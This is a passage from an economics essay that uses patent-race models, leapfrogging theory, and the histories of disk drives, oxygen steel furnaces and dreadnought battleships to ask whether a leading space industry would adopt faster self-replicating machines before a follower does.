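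In a 1982 model, Gilbert and Newbery let the follower compete for the invention and reached the opposite conclusion. Suppose the leader will earn $100 billion if it gets the patent and remains a monopolist. If the follower gets it, the two will compete, and the leader will earn $30 billion and the follower $40 billion. The patent is then worth $70 billion to the leader but only $40 billion to the follower. The leader outbids the follower because competition would reduce their combined profit. This advantage disappears if the new technology is good enough to drive the leader out. The follower would then earn the whole $100 billion, and both would bid up to that amount.

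In the model, as in an auction, whoever spends the most is certain to get the patent, which then keeps out everyone except the leader with its old technology. Research on molecular machines is much less predictable, and a patent would hardly stop a rival state from building the same machines on another asteroid. The result also assumes that the follower can't sell its invention to the leader. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the leader has no special reason to invent first if it can buy the patent afterwards. A space company might well sell its design to the leader, but a rival state probably wouldn't.

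Several established powers might also share the lead. Each would like to keep the follower out, but would prefer that another pay for the research. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, found that this free-riding can undo the incumbents' advantage. A joint venture would avoid the problem, but the incumbents have an incentive to form one only if the patent doesn't offer a major cost improvement. A replicator generation that doubles a hundred times as fast would be a very large one, so the model gives little reason to expect the leaders to unite.

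Jennifer Reinganum made the more realistic assumption in 1983 that spending on research raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Return to the leader with $60 billion of old income and a new technology that would bring the inventor $100 billion and leave the loser with nothing. Suppose that either side can pay for an extra 10 per cent chance of inventing it first. For the follower, that chance is worth $10 billion. For the leader, it depends on what will happen if its own research fails:

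| Chance that the follower succeeds if the leader doesn't | What failure leaves the leader, on average | Value to the leader of an extra 10 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | $4 billion |
| One half | $30 billion | $7 billion |
| Certain | Nothing | $10 billion |

Unless the follower is certain to succeed, the leader has less to gain from research than the follower does, and will do less of it. This is again the replacement effect, in a weaker form that shrinks as the threat from the follower grows. The result holds for innovations that make the old technology worthless, and for some lesser ones. But Gilbert reports that if the old technology remains a close substitute, the leader may invest more than twice as much as the follower.

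Treating research as uncertain fits the space industry much better than treating it as an auction. It is less clear whether the new machines would make the old ones worthless. Machines that double every few days would soon dwarf an industry that doubles yearly, but the old factories could keep working, and a leader that lost the race could still switch to the new machines later. Reinganum's model also assumes that a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now, whereas success in an engineering programme that may take decades would depend heavily on what each side had already learned.

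Gilbert and Newbery argued that the difference came from assumptions about who moves first, not from uncertainty. Vickers concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when each firm has to fix its research effort permanently at the outset. The order can matter a great deal. In Etro's model in *Innovation by Leaders*, the incumbent commits to a level of research before the others, and anyone can enter the race freely. The replacement effect then disappears, and the incumbent has more incentive to invest than any outsider. A space power could make such a commitment credible by building large laboratories in public, but few rivals could enter the race freely.

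### Racing in secret

Other models follow a race step by step, so that each side can react to the other's progress. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg and colleagues study two firms that need a fixed number of steps to finish. In each period a firm can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Each firm knows how far its rival had got by the end of the last period, but not which move its rival is making now.

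Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, one step costs $5 billion and two steps cost $20 billion. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the follower rushes and takes two steps while the leader takes one, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning the prize. The follower's expected gain is $50 billion minus $20 billion, or $30 billion. If the leader also takes two steps, it wins because it has done more research in total, and the follower loses its $20 billion.

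Both sides have to be unpredictable. If the leader always rushed, the follower would give up and the leader would be wasting money. If the leader never rushed, the follower would always catch up. In equilibrium, the leader takes the cheap step instead of rushing 40 per cent of the time, just often enough for the follower to break even on average if it rushes. The follower gives up 70 per cent of the time and rushes 30 per cent of the time. A follower that is two steps behind can't catch up in one period, so it drops out and the leader finishes without rushing.

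The follower has a chance only because the leader learns of its progress late. As that delay shrinks to nothing, the follower drops out as soon as it falls behind at all. In space, the rivals could probably see how large each other's industries were, but a laboratory on Earth might hide a new replicator until it was ready to launch. The assumption about secrecy therefore fits quite well, but the assumption that success takes a known number of steps fits badly. Fudenberg and colleagues also consider research in two uncertain stages, where a follower that is lucky in the first stage can jump ahead and may make the leader quit. A programme that first had to prove that a molecular assembler works at all, and then turn it into a factory, would be closer to this version.

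A leader may also reduce its effort without being fooled. Gilbert describes a 2003 model by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research keeps contributing to the chance of success. The leader can then rely on what it already knows, while the follower works harder to catch up. If each additional year of experience adds less to that chance than the one before, the follower always invests more than the leader.

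The outcome also depends on how fiercely the two sides compete with their existing products. Vickers examined a sequence of patent races and found that intense competition can make one firm increasingly dominant, while milder competition can lead the firms to overtake each other in turn. Rivals competing for the same asteroids would be closer to the first case, and companies serving separate markets on Earth would be closer to the second.

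Reinganum (1985), in *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations*, observed that researchers in this field kept reversing one another's results by replacing assumptions with others about as plausible. On balance, the models suggest that a wealthy leader has good reason to innovate if it takes the follower seriously, and much less reason if it doesn't. A follower's best chance is therefore a new generation of machines that the leader thinks is impossible or many years away.

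In most of these models, coming second is worth little because the winner holds the patent. A space leader that gets the new machines second can still keep its lead if it switches soon enough, so its main concern is to avoid a long delay in adopting them. Vickers and Christopher Harris studied a race in which one side wants only to stop the other from winning, and found that this aim gives it a strategic advantage. But if the new machines doubled every four days, a leader with a seed 1,000 times as large as the follower's would have only about 40 days to switch.

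## Whether older factories hold the leader back

A leader with only 40 days to switch would have to recognize almost immediately that the follower's machines were better, which may be hard if it has become very good at running its older ones. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, showed how experience and high wages can lead every firm in a leading country to reject a new technology that later lets another country overtake it.

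### A technology that pays only for the follower

In their model, two countries called Britain and America have equal numbers of workers, who produce either food or manufactured goods. Food workers are equally productive in both countries. Productivity in manufacturing rises with how much the country has already produced using its current technology, but each extra unit of experience helps less than the one before. Firms learn freely from others in the same country but not from abroad, because people pass on practical know-how mainly through personal contact.

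Britain starts so far ahead that it makes all the manufactured goods and America grows all the food. If consumers spend a share $\mu$ of their income on manufactured goods, British workers earn that share of world income and American workers earn the rest. With equal workforces, the ratio of British to American wages is

$$\frac{w_B}{w_A} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

If manufactured goods take 60 per cent of spending, British wages are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times American wages.

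A new technology appears. It would be better than the old one if firms had equal experience with both, but nobody has used it yet. Suppose a beginner using it produces 80 per cent as much per worker as a practised British firm with the old technology. A British firm that switched would lose a fifth of its output. An American firm pays only two-thirds of the British wage, so the new technology is profitable there if it is more than two-thirds as productive as Britain's old one.

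When American manufacturers are 80 per cent as productive as British ones, a tenth of American workers move into manufacturing, and the ratio of British to American wages drops at once from 1.5 to 1.25. American firms then improve faster than British ones, which have little left to learn about the old technology. By the time American productivity catches up, a fifth of American workers are in manufacturing. As soon as America pulls ahead, it switches entirely to manufacturing and Britain starts to grow food. Once American firms are more than 1.5 times as productive, Britain grows nothing but food and can then leapfrog America in the same way.

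A British firm could foresee all this and still not switch. It can learn from other British firms for free, so its best plan is to keep the old technology while they gain experience with the new one, and to switch later. Every firm reasons the same way, so none of them switches.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for this kind of leapfrogging:

1. Wages are much higher in the leading country than in its challengers.
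2. The new technology looks unproductive at first to producers who are experienced with the old one.
3. Experience with the old technology is not very useful with the new one.
4. The new technology can eventually become much more productive than the old.

### What replaces cheap labour

A fully automated industry pays no wages, so a latecomer can't undercut the leader by using cheaper labour. A robot on an asteroid would cost about the same to run whoever owned it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that automation could reverse the gains poorer countries have made in the world economy, partly because it removes their advantage in cheap labour.

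Cheap land might partly replace cheap labour as a latecomer's advantage, but rents are high only where space is scarce, and a young space industry would have plenty of unused rock and sunlight. In *Technology and the Life Cycle of Cities*, Brezis and Krugman (1997) applied the same idea of latecomer advantage to cities, where new centres can compete using an untried technology because their rents and wages are lower.

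The growth a producer gives up by switching is a closer counterpart to the wage. Suppose practice has cut the doubling time of the leader's factories to one year, while the follower's copies of the original design still double every two years. Switching to a new kind of machine that at first doubled every 18 months would speed up the follower's growth but slow the leader's. If the follower could also copy the leader's improvements, switching would at first slow both producers' growth.

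A follower determined to overtake might accept several years of slower growth for a chance to catch up, because even perfect copies of the leader's factories would leave it permanently behind. The leader has no such reason to accept a temporary loss.

### How long the new machines would look worse

Early molecular machines would almost certainly look worse than working factories. A probe that places one atom a second is too slow for production, and the first assemblers might depend on conventional chemical plants for all their molecules. How long the machines looked worse would depend on how quickly they improved with practice.

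Suppose the leader's old factories double every year throughout, while the new machines double every 18 months at first. Suppose also that the new machines' growth rate doubles with every three doublings of their stock, the middle of the range Davidson and Hadshar gave for robots.

| Time since the follower started | Doubling time of the new machines | Growth of the follower's stock | Growth of the leader's industry |
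|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | None | None |
| 2.2 years | 12 months | 3.4 times | 4.5 times |
| 4.3 years | 6 months | 27 times | 20 times |
| 6.1 years | 1 month | about 5,800 times | 70 times |

The follower falls further behind for a little over two years and takes nearly four to return to its original position relative to the leader. Until then, anyone judging the new machines by their results would call them a failure, but a little over two years after that, the machines double every month.

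The new machines match the old ones after about 26 months. If the leader can copy the follower's latest design then, it loses almost nothing by waiting. The follower's stock has grown only 3.4-fold, so a leader that starts with ten times the follower's original seed immediately has three times as many of the new machines. But if the leader's engineers have to gain all the experience themselves, their first machines will still double only every 18 months, and switching would look as unattractive in the sixth year as it did at the start.

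The mechanism therefore works only if know-how stays inside each country, and replicators make know-how hard to contain. A machine that copies itself needs complete instructions for every part and process, and anyone who obtains those instructions gets most of what the follower has learned. The follower might keep some unwritten knowledge to itself, such as how to restart a plant after a breakdown, but an automated plant has to store much of that as software too.

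Some of the leader's experience would also carry over, mainly in mining, refining and solar power. More would carry over if the new generation were a faster kind of conventional factory, with light solar film and short-lived equipment.

The new machines would have a much smaller long-run advantage if the leader had already rebuilt its conventional factories for speed. In the model, even a modest advantage could be enough for the follower to overtake. If the old technology approaches a limit that the new one can exceed, the country that adopts the new one is certain to overtake eventually. In space, however, the follower might run out of unclaimed resources first.

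### Equipment that the industry soon outgrows

Labour is the only input in the model, so accumulated skill is the only source of lock-in. A real leader might also stay with the old technology because it has already paid for the equipment, or because of its organisation and politics. In a fast-growing industry, sunk equipment is probably the weakest of these three kinds of lock-in.

If the leader's industry doubles every year, half its equipment is less than a year old and three-quarters is less than two years old. In ten years, today's equipment will make up less than a thousandth of the total. Binder gives the example of a machine that lasts 30 years. The economy grows more than a billion-fold in that time, so the machine's contribution is negligible for almost all of its life.

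Owners would therefore have little reason to build such durable machines. Suppose a factory can buy either a $100,000 machine that lasts 30 years or a $60,000 one that does the same work but lasts five. At 5 per cent interest, paying off the durable machine over its lifetime costs about $6,500 a year, and the cheaper one about $13,900. In an industry that doubles every year, money spent on a machine could have doubled elsewhere, so the interest rate is effectively 100 per cent. The durable machine then costs $100,000 a year and the cheaper one about $61,900.

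Binder estimates that cutting the amount of equipment by 10 or 20 per cent would increase wear only slightly. Larger savings are less certain, because a foundation must bear its load and a cable must carry its current even if the owner needs them for only a few years.

A leader may recover the cost of some equipment within weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* gives the example of a $30,000 robot body that, working nearly full-time, pays for itself in about six weeks at current wages. Payback would take longer as robots made labour cheaper, but a leader would rarely have much unrecovered money in its robots.

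The leader could switch to faster factories and keep its old ones running as long as their output was worth more than the energy and repairs they needed. It would only have to use that output to build the new factories instead of more old ones.

### How fast an industry can change direction

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder calculates how long such a change would take if robots and AI suddenly replaced every worker in the American economy. Today, that economy makes too many consumer goods, and too little machinery and metal, to grow at its maximum rate. In Binder's model, a planner chooses the best investments across 71 industries while keeping consumption at its current level.

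Machinery and metal production start small and double within months. Energy production grows more slowly because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Even with plants running day and night and no construction delays, energy production takes 2.4 years to double. The next doubling takes 1.4 years and the third 1.1, and by then growth is close to its maximum rate. With realistic construction delays, the first doubling takes about four years. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery and metal can't expand any faster.

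Breaking up old equipment hardly helps either. When Binder's planner can demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse their components, energy production doubles at most a few months earlier. People still need most of what the old equipment produces, and much of the remaining stock is housing, which is of little use for building factories.

An established space industry would start from a better position, since it would already consist mostly of machines that make machines. But a molecular industry would need a different mix, with much more solar film and purified feedstock and far fewer lathes. If the leader needed six months to rearrange its production, it would be too late against a follower whose machines double every four days, but a follower whose machines double every six months would have doubled only once.

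Binder also has a simpler model, which can be used to estimate how much the old factories could contribute. Suppose that investors divert a constant flow of output $I$ into a new industry that reinvests everything and grows at a rate $g$. Its capital $K$ then follows

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + I, \qquad K(t) = \frac{I}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right).$$

After a few doublings, the new industry is about as large as if it had started from a single seed of size $I/g$. The rate of investment therefore has little effect on how long the economy takes to double. Diverting 13 per cent of American output would double the economy in about five years, and diverting 0.1 per cent would double it in about twelve.

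For machines that double every four days, $1/g$ is 5.8 days. The leader gains no more from diverting output, however long it continues, than it would from a single seed worth 5.8 days of production. An industry that doubles every year adds about 0.19 per cent of its capacity each day, so diverting all its output is equivalent to starting with a seed of only 1.1 per cent of its size. A leader 1,024 times as large as the follower's original seed could therefore produce the equivalent of a seed about 11 times as large as the follower's, which would give it two weeks to switch. It would need to be about 90,000 times as large to have the full 40 days.

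These figures are based on the assumption that the old factories could build the new machines as easily as they build their own. That assumption favors the leader, because lathes and furnaces can't place molecules. The old factories could make solar film, tanks and refineries for a molecular industry, but only existing assemblers could make new ones.

### Skill and patience

Accumulated skill can hold back even a leader that makes all its decisions centrally. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) describe a single producer who gets better at a technology by using it. Each technology has a maximum productivity, so the producer can keep growing only by moving to better ones. But the producer loses some expertise with each move, and loses more with a bigger leap. A highly skilled producer may therefore never switch again, while a less skilled one has less to lose, keeps switching and can eventually overtake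 the leader.

Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, found that a less advanced producer can overtake a more advanced one if producers ignore the future or heavily discount later gains, but never if they are patient enough. More patient producers also upgrade more often.

When its industry is growing rapidly, even a patient leader loses a lot by waiting. If the industry doubles every year, the resources the leader spends on six years of practice could otherwise have grown 64-fold. But machines that double every month grow 64-fold in six months, so practice that led to such machines would soon make up for the lost growth.

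The leader could also try the new machines on a small scale. If it converted 1 per cent of its factories and the experiment failed completely, its industry would be set back by only about five days. Meanwhile, its engineers would gain some of the same experience as the follower's.

A government that controlled the whole industry would avoid the trap the British firms fall into, because it would benefit from everything its engineers learned. Brezis and colleagues accept that a well-informed government could make its country better off by paying firms to adopt a technology that is still less productive than the old one. A company that could keep its discoveries secret would also have a reason to adopt the new technology early, since its competitors couldn't learn from its experience. The most vulnerable leader would be a country where many firms learned freely from one another and the government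 let them choose their own technology.

### Leadership that keeps changing hands

In the model of Britain and America, each change of leadership requires a new technology to arrive from outside. *Leapfrogging Cycles in International Competition* (Furukawa 2014) showed that leadership can also change hands repeatedly without such breakthroughs. Firms invent new goods and may manufacture them in the other country if wages are lower there. The lagging country learns from the leader's inventions by manufacturing them. If it also invents goods of its own, it has two sources of knowledge, while the leader has only its own inventions to learn from.

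If inventing is not profitable enough, firms in the lagging country only manufacture the leader's goods, and their country never overtakes. If inventing is profitable enough, leadership alternates for ever, provided that

$$\phi > \frac{2(1+G)}{1+P}.$$

Here $\phi$ measures how much the lagging country learns from a foreign invention compared with one of its own, and cannot exceed 1. $G$ is the fractional growth of the leader's knowledge in one period. $P$ is the profit on an invention as a multiple of its production cost, discounted because it arrives a period later. Overtaking is harder when the leader's knowledge grows faster, because the lagging country learns from the previous period's inventions, which are then further out of date.

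The condition is hard to meet. Furukawa suggests treating each period as about 20 years and valuing profits one period later at about 70 per cent of profits today. Even if the lagging country learns perfectly from abroad, meeting the condition then requires firms to charge more than 3.9 times their production costs if the leader's knowledge grows by half in each period, and more than 5.3 times if it doubles. Furukawa cites estimates that prices in some American industries were more than 2.5 times costs between 1949 and 1978. A leader in space might learn much faster than either of these growth rates, so a follower would probably need a separate breakthrough to overtake it.

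Firms in this model profit from an invention for only one period, so they have no incentive to keep their country ahead. Furukawa recognises that a government might subsidise innovation to protect the lead, but thinks the government might not see in time what the lagging country was doing.

### Organisation and politics

A leader that saw the danger might still fail to act. Brezis and colleagues mention the economist Mancur Olson's argument that successful nations accumulate rigid institutions, which eventually cripple their economies. Furukawa cites a 1996 model by Krusell and Ríos-Rull in which vested interests influence policy, producing long cycles of stagnation and growth.

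An automated industry would have few workers to oppose the new machines, but the old factories' owners, suppliers and regulators still might. The old equipment would soon be a tiny part of the industry, but these groups could permanently lose their income and authority if someone else controlled the next generation of machines. They might therefore try to delay the new machines until they could control them.

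A government might also have good reasons for delay. Freitas expected governments to stop household nanofactories from copying themselves, and a state might ban self-copying molecular machines in space until it had assessed the risks. If the follower's machines doubled every four days, they would grow about 33,000-fold while the leader conducted a 60-day safety review. To make up for this, the leader would need an old industry about three million times as large as the follower's original seed and would have to devote all of that industry's output to the new machines.

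## What incumbents did when a new generation arrived

Established producers have differed in how readily they replaced their old machines. Makers of hard disk drives often switched to a new generation late or never, while the British navy switched first and kept its lead. Steelmakers switched much faster in some countries than in others, and economists argued for years about whether the slower steelmakers had made a mistake.

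### Disk drives

The spinning disks that store data in a computer's hard drive shrank over about two decades from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and then 2.5, and each new size brought in a new group of manufacturers. Igami (2013) reports in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* that only about half the established firms made the next size, and those that did started about two years later than the newcomers. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives dried up.

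The business scholar Clayton Christensen made the industry famous in the 1990s. He argued that established firms keep improving their products beyond what customers need, which gives a rival technology an opening. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarizes the theory as saying that established firms are able to respond to the new technology but flounder anyway.

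The economist Mitsuru Igami tried to measure what made established drive makers so slow to respond. A firm that already sells old drives gains less from new ones because they replace some of its existing sales, which economists call the replacement effect. The firm may still want to switch early to discourage rivals, which they call pre-emption. Switching may also cost it more or less than it costs a newcomer.

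Igami studied the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard disk drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes competed for the same desktop computers. Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would take one size instead of the other, and from this calculated how much each kind of firm would earn against any number of competitors. The next step was to find the switching costs that best explained which firms switched, entered or quit in each year. Igami modeled every firm as looking ahead and anticipating its rivals' decisions.

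Igami then simulated the industry again, removing one influence at a time. In the 2013 draft, the gap between newcomers and incumbents is the difference between the shares of the two groups that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three influences at work | 10.3 |
| Incumbents don't worry about displacing their old drives | 5.3 |
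| No firm tries to pre-empt its rivals | 16.5 |
| Switching costs incumbents and newcomers the same | 51.7 |

To remove the fear of displacement, Igami split each incumbent into two independent companies, one making old drives and the other free to make new ones. This halved the gap. The final version, *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), puts the effect at 57 per cent or more. Pre-emption, by contrast, encouraged incumbents to switch. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), 38 per cent fewer incumbents would have switched in the long run if they had ignored the effect of switching on newcomers.

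The finding on costs is less certain. In the draft, starting to make 3.5-inch drives costs a newcomer 2.3 times as much as an incumbent, which suggests that clumsy organisation was not why incumbents were slow. But a newcomer's cost includes setting up a company, and it could recover most of that by selling the company. If we count only what it could not recover, its cost is less than a third of an incumbent's. Igami accepts that newcomers may have been better at innovation, so clumsy organisation could still partly explain why incumbents were slow.

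In the model, an incumbent's chance of switching to the new drives in a given year also depends on timing. It rises to 37 per cent shortly before 1988, when demand was about to take off, and then falls to 1 per cent. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, so an incumbent that had not switched could not expect to recover the cost of doing so and was better off giving up.

Switching late did not by itself put incumbents out of business. The number of incumbents making 3.5-inch drives peaked at seven and the number of newcomers at ten. In 1998, four of the incumbents and three of the newcomers were still in business. Being first didn't guarantee success either. Rodime, a Scottish company, was the first to make the new drives in volume, in 1983, but in 1991 it announced that it would file for bankruptcy and stop manufacturing. Its head start did not compound because disk drives,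 unlike self-replicating factories, can't make more of themselves.

A space company that sells metal or power to a limited market would be in much the same position as the drive makers. It could put the new replicators in an independent subsidiary, which was the remedy in Igami's simulation. But the largest cause of delay in Igami's study would hardly affect a state that only wanted more industrial capacity.

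Products a firm has already sold can even push it to innovate. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a study of the chipmakers Intel and AMD by Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon. They estimated that Intel would have improved its processors slightly faster without AMD, because most customers already owned a computer and would replace it only for a better one. A company that sold replicators would face this pressure strongly, since its customers could copy the machines they already had.

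Incumbents also switch sooner when latecomers will be shut out. In another of Igami's simulations, firms know in advance that a broad patent will let only the first firms to switch make the new drives. Seven of the 11 incumbents then switch in the first year, and no newcomer gets in. A leader in space would have a similar reason to move quickly if the first user of a new replicator could claim territory and keep everyone else out.

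### Oxygen furnaces

In 1952 an Austrian company invented the basic oxygen furnace, which turns molten iron into steel by blowing oxygen through it. The process took about 45 minutes, compared with six hours in the older open-hearth furnace. Japanese steelmakers adopted it quickly. *Technology Adoption, Learning by Doing, and Productivity* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2005) reports that the furnace's share of the country's steel rose from 4.1 per cent in 1957 to 83.4 per cent in 1968.

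American steelmakers started with a much larger stock of open hearths, and several economists accused them of falling behind through bad decisions. David Tarr, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations* (1980) that these critics had confused building new capacity with replacing old capacity. Nobody should have built another open hearth after 1956, but a company that already owned a good one had little reason to scrap it. An oxygen furnace cost about $18 per ton of capacity and saved at most $1.10 a ton in running costs, a return of about 6 per cent a year. If scrap metal cost 40 per cent more than molten iron, replacing a new open hearth made sense only at interest rates below about 2 per cent.

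Under Tarr's rule, a producer uses the new furnaces for all its growth and scraps nothing. If its output grows by a fraction $r$ each year, the new furnaces' share of output after $t$ years is

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^t}.$$

The same decision then leads to very different results, depending on how fast the producer is growing:

| Growth of output | Share after 1 year | Share after 5 years | Share after 11 years |
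|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 15.2 per cent a year (Japan, 1957 to 1968) | 13% | 51% | 79% |
| Doubling every year | 50% | 97% | 99.95% |

The rule predicts almost all of the actual rise in Japan without assuming that Japanese managers had special foresight. But the oxygen furnace also produced much of the growth that made it easy to adopt. Nakamura and Ohashi estimate that Japanese output would have grown by only 2.3 per cent a year without it.

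Japanese companies also retired old furnaces. At the six largest producers, open hearths' share of output fell from 87.2 to 7.5 per cent. Open-hearth output fell by more than half, even though total output grew almost fivefold. Some companies rebuilt their old plants. *Conversion of Open-Hearth Shops into Basic Oxygen Furnace Shops* (Toyoda, Nakajima and colleagues, 1968), written by engineers at one of the six, describes this process.

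To compare countries, Tarr divided the increase in steel made in oxygen furnaces by the increase in total steel production. A ratio above 100 per cent means that producers were replacing old furnaces as well as adding new ones. The United States had a ratio of 132 per cent for 1956 to 1964 and 356 per cent for 1964 to 1974, the highest of 28 countries in both periods.

This measure favors countries that grow slowly. Suppose two countries each replace 25.6 million tons of old capacity with oxygen furnaces and use oxygen furnaces for all their growth. The country that grows by 10 million tons scores 356 per cent, while the one that grows by 40 million scores 164 per cent. The American scores therefore suggest that the industry wasn't building the wrong furnaces, but they don't prove that it closed old ones soon enough. A country's growth also can't explain differences between its plants. *The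 Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms* (Oster 1982) found that adoption depended on the size of the firm and on how profitable the new furnace would be at each plant. Tarr himself notes that the largest American firms were the slowest to adopt it at first.

In data from individual Japanese steel plants, productivity fell by more than 14 per cent when a plant adopted the oxygen furnace, because its workers' experience with open hearths no longer helped. Nakamura and Ohashi found that the more productive plants were still more likely to switch, contrary to the theory that skill locks producers into an old technology. These plants switched just after their productivity with the old furnaces had peaked.

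Nakamura and Ohashi attribute the speed of the change to a cheap licence. Japan's industry ministry negotiated for all the country's steelmakers together, and they paid less than half a cent per ton of steel. The patent's owner asked North American firms for 15 to 25 cents or more. A leader might adopt a new replicator just as readily if it could get the design cheaply, even if its engineers had to start learning again.

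Yawata, Japan's largest steel producer, was also the first in the country to adopt the basic oxygen furnace. By 1962 it had developed a better oxygen lance, which reduced spillage, and a system for recovering waste gas. Nakamura and Ohashi (2011), in *Effects of Re-invention on Industry Growth and Productivity*, credit these improvements with about 30 per cent of the furnace's productivity growth in Japan. Yawata had the most to gain from them because it made the most steel this way. It shared them freely with its Japanese rivals but charged foreign ones, and by the late 1970s U.S. Steel was among the companies using them under licence.

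Owning a lot of old equipment did have some effect on how plants switched to new technology. Nakamura and Ohashi (2012), in *Intra-plant diffusion of new technology*, found that large plants tended to adopt the oxygen furnace earlier than small ones but keep their open hearths longer. Keeping old equipment longer would matter little in an industry that doubled every year.

A fast-growing producer can still choose the wrong machines. The Soviet Union first made steel commercially with a version of the oxygen furnace in 1956, but its plan for 1959 to 1965 assigned 79 per cent of new capacity to older open-hearth furnaces. A. F. Myrtsymov, the Soviet representative on a United Nations steel committee, criticised the plan in a trade journal in 1961, and the argument apparently reached the highest levels of government. If an industry that doubled every year made a similar choice in a seven-year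 plan, it would grow 128-fold, but most of what it built would be obsolete.

In Tarr's figures for 1964 to 1974, centrally planned economies averaged only 33 per cent, compared with 100 for the others. Tarr (1985), in *The Efficient Diffusion of Steel Technology Across Nations*, concludes that central planning and state ownership both delayed efficient decisions, but could not clearly separate their effects. A government that controls a whole industry may avoid the trap that British firms fall into in Brezis and colleagues' model, but the steel figures suggest that it may stick to an outdated plan instead.

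### Battleships

Britain built the first of a new kind of battleship, even though it had the most to lose from one. HMS Dreadnought, launched in February 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns and used steam turbines. Until then, according to The National Interest's *Dreadnought*, the Royal Navy had been 25 first-class battleships ahead of any foreign navy, but in the new class its lead was one ship.

Critics accused Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, of throwing away Britain's advantage. But other navies were already planning battleships armed only with big guns (Abbatiello 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*, in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online). If Britain had waited, its old fleet would still have lost much of its value, and a rival might have had the first modern ship.

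Fisher's decision also relied on Britain's shipyards. Ross's *Dreadnought* (2004) explains that the British reset the race because they thought they could build faster than the Germans. They finished the first ship in about a year. Germany launched its first dreadnought, the Nassau, in 1908 (History Skills, *When steel giants ruled the waves*). *The Story Of The HMS Dreadnought* (All That's Interesting) counts 29 British dreadnoughts and 17 German ones when war began in 1914.

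Britain had kept its lead, with about 1.7 ships for every German one. It built about 3.6 ships a year over eight years, while Germany built about 2.8 a year over six. As a rough estimate, Britain's two-year head start accounts for about seven of the 12 ships in its lead, and faster building accounts for the other five.

The arrival of a new generation of warships helped Germany gain on the naval powers other than Britain. In 1906, the naval yearbook Jane's ranked Germany fifth, behind Britain, the United States, France and Japan, but by 1914 it was Britain's main challenger. A new generation of machines can thus help a latecomer pass mid-ranked competitors even if the leader stays ahead.

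### What the old producers could reuse

Dreadnought made Britain's older battleships less valuable, but the shipyards and gun factories that had built them kept their value. Steelmakers with blast furnaces could likewise keep using them when oxygen furnaces arrived, because an oxygen furnace needs molten iron. The electric furnace runs mostly on scrap and doesn't need a blast furnace, so small companies could enter the industry with little capital. In Japan, smaller firms made about 80 per cent of electric-furnace steel.

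A latecomer therefore has a better chance if the new machines don't depend on things the leader already owns. A compact molecular seed that could mine and refine its own materials would be more like an electric furnace, while a nanofactory that relied on the same mines, refineries and solar panels as the leader's old factories would be more like an oxygen furnace.

Incumbents that could reuse their old assets did not always switch to the new generation. The disk drive makers had engineers, customers and probably lower overall costs than newcomers, but about half of them never switched, and they were still earning money from their old products. The Royal Navy had no income from battleship sales to protect, and it knew that its rivals were about to build better ships. A state that ran its own space industry and watched its rivals closely would be more like the navy.

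The navy also had time, because Germany's first dreadnought came about two years after Britain's. The drive makers that switched were also about two years late. For replicators, the effect of such a delay depends on how fast the new machines double. If the new machines double every six months, the follower's stock grows 16-fold in two years. A leader whose old industry starts at 1,024 times the size of the follower's seed and doubles yearly could easily make up for that, provided its old factories could build the new machines. If the new machines double every month, the follower would overtake that leader well before it switched.

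None of these industries used machines that copy themselves, so a leader in space can take only limited reassurance from the steel case. According to the growth argument, a leader that doubled its capacity every year could have half of it in new machines within a year, but this assumes it can get as many of them as it wants. A steelmaker could order oxygen furnaces without already owning one, and Britain's yards could build dreadnoughts without one to copy. Similarly, the leader's existing factories could make a faster kind of conventional factory, but a late leader would have to grow molecular machines from a seed, however fast its old industry was growing.

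## How long a follower can wait before the resources are taken

A follower that expects much faster machines within ten years could land ordinary factories now, or keep its money and wait. Planners of interstellar voyages face a similar choice, because a faster ship that leaves later may overtake one that leaves today. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story "Far Centaurus", a crew flies for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who set out later have already settled there.

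### When a starship should leave

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out the best time to go. Suppose that the trip would take $\tau_0$ years at today's top speed, and that the top speed doubles every $h$ years. A crew that waits $t$ years before leaving arrives after a total of

$$t + \frac{\tau_0}{2^{t/h}}.$$

Waiting another year brings an earlier arrival as long as it shortens the flight by more than a year. If speeds double every $h$ years, this holds until the flight time falls to $h/\ln 2$, or about 1.44 times $h$. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, gives the example of a trip that takes 100 years with today's ships, when speeds double every 15 years. A crew that leaves at once arrives in year 100. A crew that waits 33 years gets a ship 4.6 times as fast, flies for 22 years and arrives in year 55. If the trip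 would take less than 22 years with today's ships, leaving at once gives the earliest arrival.

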